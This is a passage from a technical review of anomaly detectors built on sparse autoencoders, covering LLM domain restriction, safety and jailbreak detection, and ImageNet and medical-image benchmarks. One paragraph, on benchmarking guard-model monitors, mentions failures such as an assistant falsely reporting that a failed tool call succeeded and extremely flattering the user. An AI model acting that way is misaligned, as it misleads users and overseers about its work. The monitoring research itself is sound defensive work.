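Unusual combinations are the basis of a method for a different problem, recognising text on the wrong subject. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, wanted an assistant built for one domain to turn away requests from others. Their detector trains only on texts from the right domain. It uses Gemma 2 2B or 9B with an existing SAE of about 16,000 latents at each layer, and processes a text as follows:

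1. Encode the activation of every token at every layer, and average each latent's strength over the tokens.
2. Remove latents that fire on a large share of general text, since they carry little information about the subject.
3. Keep the ten strongest latents at each layer and discard their strengths.
4. Score how usual it is for each of these ten to occur with each of the ten at the next layer.

For step 4, let $C(i,j)$ be the number of familiar texts in which latent $i$ is among the ten at one layer and latent $j$ is among the ten at the next. The estimated probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ is

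$$p(j\mid i) = \frac{C(i,j)+\alpha}{\sum_{j'}C(i,j') + \alpha D},$$

where $D$ is the number of latents and $\alpha$ is a constant that keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. The score is the average of $-\log p(j\mid i)$ over the 100 pairs at each step between layers, averaged again over all the steps.

Suppose latent $i$ is among the ten in 100 familiar texts. Each of those texts also has ten latents at the next layer, so the sum in the denominator is 1,000. If latent $j$ follows in 90 of those texts, with $\alpha = 1$ and $D = 16{,}384$, then $p(j\mid i) = 91/17{,}384$ and the pair adds 5.3 to the total before averaging. A latent that never followed $i$ adds 9.8. A text can therefore get a high score even if all its latents are common in familiar texts, as long as they occur in unfamiliar pairs.

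Shaheen and Mendelson first tried a cruder version, which listed every latent or combination of latents that had occurred in familiar texts and measured how much of a new text was on the list. The average AUROC was 0.845 with single latents, 0.916 with pairs from adjacent layers, and 0.913 with triples. The single-latent version is close to Johnston and colleagues' count of unseen latents, so the improvement supports the idea that combinations carry extra information. However, a single stray text is enough to put a latent on the list, which weakens the test more for single latents than for pairs. Weighting each latent by how often it occurs in familiar texts would have been a stronger baseline.

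### Dense baselines for text

The main comparison was with a *likelihood ratio*. This method fine-tunes a copy of Gemma on the familiar texts and compares the probabilities that the copy and the original give to a new text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of texts like the familiar ones, so a small increase suggests that the text is from elsewhere. The table gives AUROCs for some of the tests:

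| Familiar and unfamiliar text | Transitions, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; sentences from film reviews | 0.978 | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Newsgroup posts; whole film reviews | 0.917 | 0.998 | 0.954 | 0.995 |
| One section of the news; the other three (average) | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Five kinds of request to an assistant; two other kinds | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
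| Requests of 150 narrow kinds; requests of no such kind | 0.739 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.849 |

The likelihood ratio detected unfamiliar texts almost perfectly when they differed from the familiar ones in both style and subject (far-OOD). The SAE method did much better on news, where the sections share a style but differ in subject (near-OOD). It did worst with 150 kinds of request, ranging from banking to car repairs. Shaheen and Mendelson think the latents are too coarse to separate such narrow categories. Another reason may be that such varied familiar texts leave few pairs of latents that have never occurred together.

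The likelihood ratio depends on the whole network, so this comparison does not show whether the sparse code is better than the activations it came from. Shaheen and Mendelson addressed this with an ablation that replaced the SAE latents with the 32 strongest coordinates of the raw activation, again without their values, and used a different method for scoring the sequence. The average AUROC on news was 0.753, compared with 0.912 for SAE latents scored the same way. But a list of the strongest coordinates is a poor summary of a dense activation, in which information is spread over all the values. Mahalanobis distance or PCA would have been a stronger baseline.

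The method's mistakes on news were often reasonable. When business news was the familiar domain, the technology stories it failed to flag were mostly about company finances, such as a report of higher profits at Intel. Shaheen and Mendelson also use the latents' labels to explain why the method did not flag such stories. This explanation is unconvincing because they selected the pairs with the highest values of $-\log p$, which raised the score the most and so cannot explain why it was low. For a story about Microsoft's messaging software, two of the selected pairs end in a latent labelled with electron interactions and superconductivity.

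### Familiar latents at unfamiliar strengths

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, compared sparse and dense detectors more broadly. For each of six language models, they collected about 206,000 activations from the ends of safe answers. They trained SAEs and fitted detectors on this data alone, then tested whether the detectors could pick out harmful content, toxic language and responses to jailbreaks.

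One of their sparse detectors groups the SAE codes of safe answers with K-means. It scores a new answer by its distance from the nearest group's centre, using only the latents that fire most often on safe answers (25 to 400, depending on the model). A second detector adapts the SAE to each group and scores a new answer by its reconstruction error. Averaged over the five larger models, the two detectors had AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909, compared with 0.893 for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations and 0.903 for a mixture of Gaussians. Sparse and dense detectors were again about equal.

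Differences this small mean little, because Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. The settings affect the results far more than the choice of method does. On one model, Ministral 8B, using 100 groups instead of 50 lowered the first detector's AUROC from 0.914 to 0.768.

Two methods that compress all activations with one trained encoder did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.692 and 0.491. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that a single compressed description, such as a standard autoencoder's, does not work for this task. But they trained these encoders mainly to map safe answers close to one or more centres, rather than to reconstruct activations. An AUROC of 0.491 is no better than guessing, so that encoder probably learned nothing useful. Neither result shows how well PCA or a plain narrow autoencoder, the alternatives in the original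 argument, would do.

The sparse codes also suggest how unsafe answers differ from safe ones. Within each group, Chen and colleagues listed the latents that fired on more than half of the safe answers and those that fired on more than half of the unsafe answers. The two lists were nearly identical. The number of latents on both lists, divided by the number on at least one, had a median of at least 0.94 for every model. The detector therefore worked because these latents had unusual strengths, as in the example of the tripled vector, which a count of unseen latents would not measure. Unseen latents may also have fired, because the analysis covered only the latents most common in safe answers.

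### Unfamiliar but harmless

Another problem with using an anomaly detector for safety is that most unfamiliar text is harmless. Chen and colleagues set the first detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of familiar safe answers, then gave it harmless text from two new sources. It flagged 12% to 92% of this text, depending on the model. When they counted the new text among the safe examples, the AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750. The AUROC was below 0.5 on three of the six models, which means the detector tended to rank unsafe answers as more normal than safe ones.

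They fixed this by rescaling the scores separately in each group, using labels for 1% of the unsafe answers and 1% of the new harmless text. This raised the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986. Grouping helped because unsafe answers and new harmless text mostly fell into different groups. But 1% of the unsafe answers is about 3,100 examples per model, and a detector that needs these labels is no longer unsupervised. Chen and colleagues recommend using such detectors alongside supervised systems, not in place of them.

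Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how much other detectors can add to *guard models*, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They trained guard models on data that excluded seven kinds of failure, such as an assistant claiming that a tool worked when it had returned an error, or flattering the user to an extreme degree. At a threshold with few false alarms, the guard model alone caught 39% of these unfamiliar failures. Adding Mahalanobis distance and *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, raised this to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a guard model with 20 times as many parameters. Both added detectors are dense, and Feng and colleagues did not test any based on SAEs.

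## Unfamiliar images and sparse codes

In a standard test for detecting unfamiliar inputs in image classification, a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet receives images of other things, and a detector has to tell them apart from ordinary ImageNet images. Researchers have published scores on this test for dozens of dense detectors, and in 2026 two groups added detectors that use SAEs. A third group tried SAEs on medical images.

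### The ImageNet test

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, describe the usual version of the test, which has five unfamiliar sets in two groups:

- **Near-OOD:** SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 further categories of the larger ImageNet collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that its makers selected by hand.
- **Far-OOD:** iNaturalist (photographs of plant and animal species), Textures (surfaces and patterns) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs from Flickr).

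With 1,000 diverse classes, it is hard to say which other categories are close in meaning. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so "near" here mostly means "hard to detect". Among detectors added to an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, the best near-OOD AUROC was 78.2% (guessing gives 50%), and the same detector scored 95.7% on far-OOD sets. None of the roughly 40 methods was best throughout.

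ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and sculptures of ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues count these images as familiar, because a blurry dog is still a dog and the classifier should still label it as one. Under this rule, flagging them is an error, and most detectors' near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10%. Other papers count the same images as unfamiliar and treat flagging them as correct. A high score on corrupted images can therefore be a strength or a weakness, depending on whether the detector is meant to catch new objects or any change in the images.

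### ViM and the discarded directions

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known low-dimensional detector, which combines the classifier's confidence with the part of an activation that a PCA-like model discards. A classifier's last layer turns the activation into one number per class, called a *logit*, and larger logits mean higher probabilities. ViM adds one more logit for an imaginary class, "none of these".

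To compute it, Wang and colleagues apply PCA with $D$ components to the training activations, but measure from the point $o$ where the logits are as close to zero as possible, instead of from the mean. With the components as the columns of $U$, the length of the discarded part is

$$\rho(x) = \big\lVert (I-UU^\top)(x-o) \big\rVert .$$

The extra logit is $\alpha\rho(x)$, where $\alpha$ is the average largest logit on training images divided by the average $\rho$. This puts the extra logit on the same scale as the others. The detector's score is the probability of the imaginary class,

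$$\frac{e^{\alpha\rho(x)}}{e^{\alpha\rho(x)}+\sum_c e^{\ell_c(x)}},$$

where $\ell_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Suppose the average largest logit is 10 and the average $\rho$ is 5, so $\alpha = 2$. An image whose largest logit is 12, with the others far lower, gets a score of 0.12 if its $\rho$ is 5 and 0.98 if its $\rho$ is 8.

$\rho$ and the logits are better at detecting different kinds of unfamiliar images. On BiT, a convolutional network similar to ResNet, $\rho$ alone had an AUROC of 97.7 on Textures, while a score based only on the logits had 81.1. On iNaturalist, $\rho$ had 76.8 and the logits had 84.5. The species photographs in iNaturalist had the smallest discarded parts of any unfamiliar set, so there was little for $\rho$ to measure. Over four unfamiliar sets, the averages were 84.1 for $\rho$, 78.5 for the logits and 90.9 for ViM. On a *vision transformer* (ViT), which processes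 an image as a sequence of patches much as a language model processes tokens, the averages were 92.9 for $\rho$, 94.9 for the logits and 96.2 for ViM.

ViM's model is low-dimensional only in a loose sense. On the ViT, whose activations have 768 dimensions, it keeps 512 directions and measures how much of each activation lies in the other 256. It also uses the same subspace for all classes, although each class could have its own.

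Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, rank directions by how much they affect the logits rather than by variance. Using only the directions that hardly affect the logits detected far-OOD images better than using whole activations. For near-OOD images, some existing detectors improved when they used only the directions that affect the logits most.

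### The missing comparison of reconstruction errors

ViM's $\rho$ is essentially a PCA reconstruction error, and an SAE has a reconstruction error too. Comparing how well the two detect unfamiliar images would help settle whether an SAE's error is a better detector than a narrow autoencoder's. There appears to be no published comparison.

Olson and colleagues came closest to testing whether reconstruction error can detect unfamiliar images. They measured how well SAEs trained on ImageNet activations reconstruct the activations of images from the near-OOD and far-OOD sets. The error fell as more latents were active, and TopK SAEs did well. But Olson and colleagues counted a low error on unfamiliar images as a success, whereas detecting those images requires a high error. Their main text gives no AUROC for the error and no comparison with PCA.

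Either model may not have a high error on unfamiliar inputs. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct points far from all the training data. The tripled vector in the three-vector example is a simple case, since PCA and the SAE both reconstruct it without error. The new image detectors avoid this problem by using the SAE's latents or directions instead of its error.

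### SAID

In July 2026, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced SAID, which compares an image's sparse codes with the average codes of the class that the classifier predicts. It works as follows:

1. Choose four layers of a trained classifier, from early to late, and train a TopK SAE on each layer's activations for the ImageNet training images.
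2. Encode all the training images, and average the codes of each class at each layer. With 1,000 classes and four layers, this gives 4,000 mean codes.
3. Run a new image through the classifier and note the predicted class $c$. At each layer $l$, compute the cosine similarity between the image's code $z_l$ and the mean code $\mu_{c,l}$.
4. Average the similarities, and flag the image if the result is below a threshold.

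The score is therefore

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{l} \frac{z_l\cdot\mu_{c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert\mu_{c,l}\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity depends only on the relative strengths of a code's latents, not on the code's overall strength. An image that the classifier labels a goldfish gets a high score if its latents have roughly the proportions usual for goldfish.

Karmacharya and colleagues tested SAID on the five standard sets and three more, which contain handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and medical images from COVID-19 patients. The table gives AUROCs in percent, averaged within groups of sets. Its Mahalanobis detector measures the distance to the nearest class mean instead of the overall mean, and the relative version then subtracts the distance to the data as a whole.

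| Classifier | Detector | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, OpenImage-O | Textures | Digits, clothing, medical | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | SAID | 80.0 | 94.7 | 95.3 | 98.3 | 92.4 |
| ViT | ViM | 78.2 | 94.8 | 90.2 | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| ViT | Mahalanobis | 78.9 | 94.2 | 89.3 | 93.3 | 89.4 |
| ViT | Relative Mahalanobis | 79.9 | 94.2 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 |
| ResNet-50 | SAID | 71.4 | 89.8 | 97.6 | 99.0 | 89.6 |
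| ResNet-50 | ViM | 72.0 | 89.1 | 97.6 | 98.4 | 89.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Largest logit | 76.5 | 90.2 | 88.4 | 91.9 | 87.2 |

On the ViT, SAID leads ViM by 3.1 points, but nearly nine-tenths of this lead comes from Textures and the three added sets. On the other four sets, the average lead is 0.8 points. On ResNet-50, the two methods are practically equal, though ViM has a slightly better (lower) FPR95, at 29.3% compared with 30.5% for SAID. On the near-OOD sets, using the classifier's largest logit beats both.

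### What produced SAID's lead

SAID differs from ViM in that it uses four layers instead of one, compares each image with the mean of its predicted class, and uses sparse codes. Applying the same score to raw activations, or to PCA coordinates, from the same four layers would test whether the sparse codes themselves help, but Karmacharya and colleagues do not report this control.

Adding the earlier layers to the last one raised SAID's AUROC on every unfamiliar set. Textures and corrupted images were easiest to detect at earlier layers, which respond more to surface appearance, while NINCO images were easiest to detect at the last layer. This fits the table, where SAID's lead is large on images that look unlike photographs of objects and small on ordinary photographs of new things.

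Dense detectors can use the extra layers too. A nearest-neighbour detector, which measures how far an activation is from the most similar training activations, gained more from them than SAID did. Karmacharya and colleagues reply that SAID's absolute scores are higher, but they cite their main results, where the nearest-neighbour detector apparently uses only the last layer. They also point out that SAID needs only one mean code per class and layer, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector has to store and search many training activations. A detector using raw class means would have the same practical advantage.

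The codes are also hardly sparse. The SAEs for the ViT have 2,048 latents, with 128 active at the two earlier layers and 384 at the two later ones. Performance rose with the number of active latents until about 448, though each activation has only 768 numbers. Specifying which 384 of 2,048 latents are active takes about 1,420 bits, and their strengths take about 2,690 bits at 7 bits each. The total is about two-thirds of the 6,144 bits needed to store all 768 raw numbers at 8 bits each. The rise in performance with more active latents suggests that the detector benefits from keeping more of the activation. If it benefited from describing each image with a few concepts, performance would probably peak with far fewer active latents. This makes the missing control with raw activations more important.

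SAID also had the highest average AUROC on corrupted and restyled images, which Karmacharya and colleagues count as unfamiliar. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, SAID's sensitivity to these images would count against it.

### The profile of a class

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026), a paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, uses a sparser code and only one activation per image, that of the class token. This extra token in a ViT collects information from all the patches, and the classifier takes it as input. Oh and colleagues train an SAE with 7,680 latents, 128 of them active, on this token's activation.

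Each class has a distinctive mean code, which they call its *class activation profile*. Classes share few of their strongest latents, except for similar classes such as breeds of cat. An unfamiliar image tends to activate the strongest latents of the class the classifier assigns it to, and hardly activates those of other classes. For instance, an image of a flower that is misclassified as a plant pot activates plant-pot latents, but more weakly and more evenly than images of real plant pots do. The unsafe language model answers that Chen and colleagues studied also activated familiar latents at unusual strengths.

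The detector measures this difference in shape. For the predicted class, it takes the 15% of latents with the highest mean strengths. It divides the image's strengths on these latents by their sum to get shares $P_i$, and does the same with the class profile to get shares $Q_i$. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another:

$$\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

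Suppose a class has three such latents, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An image with the same shares scores 0, and one with equal shares scores 0.24. An image that activates only the first latent scores 0.51, so an image can also count as unusual because it concentrates too much on the most typical latent. Multiplying all the strengths by the same factor leaves the score unchanged, so this detector, like SAID, would miss a familiar activation at three times its usual length.

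On the five standard sets with a ViT, the average FPR95 was 41.0%, compared with 43.4% for relative Mahalanobis distance and 47.0% for ViM. The average AUROC was 87.3, compared with 87.6 for relative Mahalanobis distance and 86.5 for ViM. With Swin, another image transformer, the lead in FPR95 over relative Mahalanobis distance shrank to 0.3 points. When the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, ViM did better, with an FPR95 of 40.2% against 45.4%.

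A supplementary comparison in *Sparsity as a Key* includes a newer version of the Mahalanobis detector, which first rescales all activations to the same length. Averaged over the five sets, this dense detector has an FPR95 of 39.5% and an AUROC of 88.7, both better than the results of the paper's own method. This undermines the conference abstract's description of the paper's FPR95 results as state of the art, although Oh and colleagues call their method highly competitive in the supplement.

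These results also help explain SAID's results. SAID averages 88.9 on the same five sets with apparently the same ViT, so a dense detector that uses only the last layer nearly matches it. When Oh and colleagues scored their own codes by cosine similarity to the class profile, much as SAID does, the AUROC dropped to 81.4. A sparse code and a class mean are therefore not enough to produce SAID's performance. The difference could come from SAID's extra layers or its denser codes.

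### Pushing an activation towards its class

In June 2026, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, proposed a detector that changes an activation and observes how the classifier responds. For each class $c$, they find the 20 SAE latents with the highest average strength on its training images. They add up the dictionary directions of these latents and scale the sum to length one, which gives a single vector $v_c$. For a new image with predicted class $c$, they add a multiple of $v_c$ to the activation at the last layer and measure how much the logit of that class changes:

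$$\Delta = \ell_c(x+\beta v_c) - \ell_c(x).$$

A large increase is a sign that the image is unfamiliar. The method works because the classifier rescales activations to a standard length before it computes the logits. Suppose $v_c = (1,0)$ and the logit is the first coordinate after rescaling to length one. Adding $v_c$ to $(10,0)$, which already points towards the class, leaves the logit at 1, while adding it to $(0,10)$ raises the logit from 0 to about 0.1. Familiar images did align with their class's vector more closely than unfamiliar ones, as the method requires.

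Chhetri and colleagues tested the method on ViTs for medical images. The unfamiliar images come from the same kind of equipment but show conditions or body parts absent from training. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

| Images | Unfamiliar classes | Perturbation | ViM | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | Two eye conditions | 93.7 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| Tissue slides | Two tissue types associated with cancer | 95.3 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
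| Endoscopy | Five classes other than healthy landmarks | 79.6 | 82.6 | 84.1 |

The perturbation method was the best of 13 detectors on retinal scans and tissue slides, though on tissue slides it only narrowly beat the next best, which scored 94.7. Chhetri and colleagues attribute the weaker endoscopy result to a lack of data. The endoscopy classifier had 2,400 training images, while each of the others had more than 60,000. The endoscopy results also varied with the number of latents and the size of the push.

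The detector gets its directions from an SAE but doesn't use a sparse code when it scores an image. By then, the 20 directions have been combined into a single dense vector per class. One could build such a vector without an SAE, for example by subtracting the overall mean activation from the class's mean activation. Chhetri and colleagues don't report a comparison with vectors built this way, so the medical results support pushing activations towards their class but don't show that the SAE's directions are better for this than simpler ones.

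### Explaining an alarm

Sparse codes might make it easier to understand why an image was flagged as unfamiliar, even if they detect such images no better than dense activations do. Karmacharya and colleagues labelled SAID's latents by showing GPT-5.5 the ImageNet images that activated each one most strongly. Their example labels include "white and brown dogs" and "spiders on a spider web".

They then tested whether the labels of an image's active latents fit the image, using 200 ImageNet images, 200 images from the unfamiliar sets and 200 corrupted or restyled images. GPT-5.5 judged the labels of each image's three strongest latents at each layer, with instructions to reject a label only if it clearly did not apply. Labels fitted ImageNet images more often than either kind of unfamiliar image, and the difference was larger at later layers.

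This is evidence that unfamiliar images activate latents outside their usual meaning, but it does not explain alarms. The labels come from ImageNet images, so they do not describe what is new. If a latent for spiders on webs fires on a photograph of cracked paint, the user can at best learn from its label what the network mistook the paint for. The result is also an average over groups of images, and Karmacharya and colleagues did not test whether, among images of the same kind, SAID flags the ones with badly fitting labels.

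The strongest latents also may not account for the score. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per latent, $z_i\mu_i/(\lVert z\rVert\lVert\mu\rVert)$, so one can calculate which of the predicted class's usual latents are weak or missing. A list of those would explain the low score more directly than the labels of the strongest latents.

Chhetri and colleagues' medical examples come closer to this. They showed a clinician groups of images that strongly activated the same latent. With each group, they included an unfamiliar image that barely activated the latent, although the classifier had confidently put it in the same class. The clinician did not know which images were which. In each case, the clinician found a feature that the group shared, such as the opening of the pylorus (the exit from the stomach), and noted that the unfamiliar image lacked it. A doctor can check an explanation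 such as "the classifier predicted pylorus, but the latent for its opening is inactive".

The researchers chose these unfamiliar images because the latent was almost inactive, so the examples show what a good explanation looks like but not how often one is available. The features they report also come from endoscopy, where the detector did worst, so interpretable latents evidently don't always come with reliable detection.

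Another option is to keep an existing detector and use an SAE only to explain its alarms. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) does this for PatchCore, which compares each patch of an image with the most similar patches from normal images. An SAE with 64 latents describes the differences between each patch and its matches. Removing one latent and recalculating the distance shows how much that latent contributed to the alarm, which the agreement test for SAID does not measure. Over 40 categories of images, a detector that used only the SAE's reconstructions kept 96% of PatchCore's AUROC on average, so an AUROC of 95 would fall to about 91. The latents therefore contain most but not all of the information that sets off PatchCore's alarms.

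## Class subspaces built from a sparse dictionary

The image detectors in the previous section used codes or directions from SAEs, but their inventors did not report whether simpler directions would have done as well under the same score. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, November 2026) reports such a test for its own method, PLUS, which picks 16 SAE directions for each class and measures how unusual an image is along them. The test replaces only these directions with principal components to show how much the sparse dictionary contributes.

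PLUS aims to catch more near-OOD images by adding its measurement to an existing detector's score. It is not meant to work as a detector by itself.

### Why near-OOD images are hard to detect

A far-OOD image mostly fails to activate the directions typical of its predicted class, but a near-OOD image activates them almost as strongly as a real member of the class does. Shin and Kim argue that this is why scores summarising the whole activation, such as its distance from the training data, hardly distinguish near-OOD images from in-distribution ones.

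There is also a statistical reason, which is that Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations along all directions, while an unfamiliar image may deviate along only a few. Suppose familiar activations vary independently along 768 directions, with a variance of 1 along each, and unfamiliar ones differ only by a shift of three standard deviations along one direction. The squared distance of familiar activations averages 768, with a standard deviation of 39. The shift raises that average by just 9, so the AUROC is about 0.56. Measuring distance along only 16 directions, including the shifted one, would reduce the standard deviation to 5.7 and raise the AUROC to about 0.82.

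Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on the similar photographs of CIFAR-10. The unfamiliar images stood out only along the 120 directions with the most variance, but the other directions still made up much of the total distance. Relative Mahalanobis distance cancels most of that contribution and raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%.

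The useful directions depend on the unfamiliar images, which are not available in advance. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used the unfamiliar images to choose which principal components to keep. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but components that suited one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others. Even a linear classifier trained directly on familiar and unfamiliar activations could not fully separate the two for the hardest sets. Some of the information needed may be missing from the activations, although a nonlinear classifier might have found more.

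PLUS selects its directions using only familiar images. It relies on the assumption that near-OOD images deviate along the directions typical of the class they resemble.

### How PLUS works

The method has six steps:

1. Rescale the activations that feed the classifier's last layer to length one, and train a TopK SAE on those of the ImageNet training images. It has 6,144 latents, 32 of them active.
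2. For each class $c$, average each latent's strength over the class's training images, and keep the 16 latents with the highest averages.
3. Find 16 perpendicular directions of length one that span the same subspace as the dictionary directions of these latents. They form the columns of a matrix $Q_c$.
4. Project up to 300 training images of the class onto the subspace and compute the covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the results, adding 0.001 to each variance so that none is close to zero.
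5. For a new image with predicted class $c$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class's mean activation $m_c$ within the subspace:

$$z(x) = u^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}u, \qquad u = Q_c^\top(x-m_c).$$

6. Express both $z$ and the existing detector's score in standard deviations above their averages on correctly classified validation images. Add half of the first to the second.

If an image is one standard deviation above average on the existing detector and four above average on $z$, its combined score is $1 + 0.5\times 4 = 3$. Shin and Kim fixed the weight of 0.5 in advance, without using unfamiliar images. Larger weights further improved near-OOD results on some networks, but far-OOD results were usually best with a weight of about 0.25.

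After step 3, the method no longer uses the individual latents. The SAE's encoder never processes the new image, and rotating the axes within the subspace leaves $z$ unchanged. Each class has a few coordinates of its own, as each region does in a mixture of factor analyzers, but here the classifier's labels define the regions. If the classifier mislabels a familiar image, the method compares it with the wrong class. ViT-B/16, the standard ViT in these tests, mislabels about 19% of ImageNet images.

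### Why not use the sparse codes?

Two images of the same class usually activate different latents. On ViT-B/16, the number of latents active on both images, divided by the number active on at least one, averages about 0.09. Each image has 32 active latents, so two images share about five. In the SAE in Oh and colleagues' detector, each class likewise uses roughly 1,440 latents, although only 128 are active on any one image.

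Such shifting codes still have a mean and a covariance within each class, so Shin and Kim's claim that they leave the distribution of a class undefined is too strong. Karmacharya and colleagues, for example, compare codes with class means in SAID. The covariance is the problem in practice, because over 6,144 latents it has almost 19 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred images. Within a fixed 16-dimensional subspace it has 136, and every image has a value for all 16 coordinates, even when the corresponding latents are inactive.

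Oh and colleagues' detector, which Shin and Kim helped to develop, scores the codes directly. Its near-OOD AUROC was 79.0% on ViT-B/16 and 76.8% on Swin-T, slightly below the 79.9% and 78.9% of the dense detector that PLUS builds on in its main comparison. But Oh and colleagues' detector was used alone, not added to the dense one. Shin and Kim's ablations don't include a signal computed from the codes, so they don't show directly that a fixed subspace is a better addition than such a signal.

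### SAE directions and principal components

The dense detector is *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), which rescales activations to length one before applying the Mahalanobis detector with one covariance matrix for all classes. Shin and Kim added $z$ to this detector with seven ways of choosing the directions or leaving them out. The table gives near-OOD AUROCs in percent. The last column gives the largest gap between each choice and the best choice on the same network, across seven networks.

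| Directions used for $z$ | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | Average, seven networks | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (existing detector alone) | 79.87 | 74.71 | 78.92 | 77.81 | – |
| Each class's 16 most active SAE latents | 81.23 | 78.22 | 80.90 | 79.73 | 0.93 |
| PCA on each class | 81.64 | 76.69 | 81.42 | 79.70 | 1.91 |
| One PCA for all classes | 80.05 | 77.01 | 79.41 | 79.20 | 2.01 |
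| Each class's 16 largest raw coordinates | 79.82 | 76.75 | 78.76 | 78.49 | 2.66 |
| 16 random SAE latents | 79.34 | 74.83 | 78.00 | 77.66 | 3.42 |
| 16 random directions | 79.57 | 74.47 | 78.49 | 77.70 | 3.75 |

SAE directions and per-class PCA perform almost equally well on average. Per-class PCA was best on five of the seven networks, including ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. SAE directions were best only on ResNet-50, and a single PCA for all classes was best on ResNet-18. Shin and Kim prefer the SAE subspace because it is never far behind the best method, but they do not claim that it is optimal.

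That is a reasonable criterion for a method meant to work on any network without tuning. But the evidence for it is limited to ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, the only networks on which SAE directions beat per-class PCA. On a ViT, PCA does slightly better and doesn't require training an SAE. Shin and Kim also report this comparison for only one existing detector, so it is unknown whether the result holds for others.

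Shin and Kim suggest that PCA does worse than the SAE on ResNet-50 because it estimates each class's directions from that class's images alone, while the SAE learns from all classes. This would matter most when activations have many dimensions and there are few images per class. But PCA also did worse on ResNet-18, whose activations have only 512 dimensions. It did better by 0.93 points on Wide-ResNet50-2, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions, the same as ResNet-50's. Fitting PCA to more than 300 images per class would test the explanation directly.

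PCA finds the directions along which a class varies most, whereas Shin and Kim's rule picks directions that are strongly present in a class, whether or not they vary much within it. Differences between the two methods' results may therefore come from the selection rule as well as the dictionary.

The size of the dictionary had little effect on four of the seven networks, where varying the number of latents from 2 to 12 times the length of the activation changed the near-OOD AUROC of $z$ alone by at most half a point. ResNet-18 did better with more latents, and the hybrid network MaxViT-T did better with fewer.

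### Choosing directions and measuring distance

Random SAE latents gave essentially no improvement, so directions from a sparse dictionary are not useful in general. They have to be typical of the predicted class. A separate ablation kept those directions and changed how PLUS measures distance along them:

| Distance within the SAE subspace | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, with the class's own covariance | 81.23 | 78.22 | 80.90 |
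| Mahalanobis, with a covariance shared by all classes | 80.61 | 74.79 | 80.35 |
| Ordinary (Euclidean) | 80.33 | 75.46 | 80.04 |

A shared covariance can miss differences in how classes vary. Suppose one class has a variance of 1.75 along one direction and 0.25 along a second, and another class has the reverse. The shared covariance averages these to 1 in both directions. Under the first class's own covariance, a deviation of 1 has a squared distance of about 0.57 along the first direction and 4 along the second. Under the shared covariance, both squared distances are 1.

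In real networks, variance differs between classes. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's variance along random directions departs from the shared variance. The typical difference was about 35% in one Swin transformer, even after they rescaled all activations to the same length, and about 22% in a ViT on which Mahalanobis distance works well.

Shin and Kim conclude that neither the subspace nor the class's own covariance is enough alone. The ResNet-50 result fits this conclusion, since using the shared covariance kept only 2% of the improvement over the existing detector. Using it kept 54% on ViT-B/16 and 72% on Swin-T, so the choice of subspace accounts for more than half of the gain on these two transformers.

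The evidence that a class's own covariance needs well-chosen directions is weaker than it looks. Using that covariance in random subspaces gave no improvement, but this may be partly due to the constant that PLUS adds to each variance. Activations of length one have a total variance of at most 1, so the average variance per direction is at most 0.0013 over 768 directions and 0.0005 over 2,048. If the test in random subspaces used the same constant of 0.001, the constant would have blurred most of the differences between directions that the class's covariance is supposed to capture.

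Another test avoids this problem by using all directions and estimating each class's full covariance with *shrinkage*, which pulls the estimate towards equal variances to make up for the lack of data. The AUROCs were 80.52, 75.58 and 79.11, so a class's own covariance helps a little without selecting directions, though selecting 16 directions helps considerably more.

### Adding PLUS to 18 detectors

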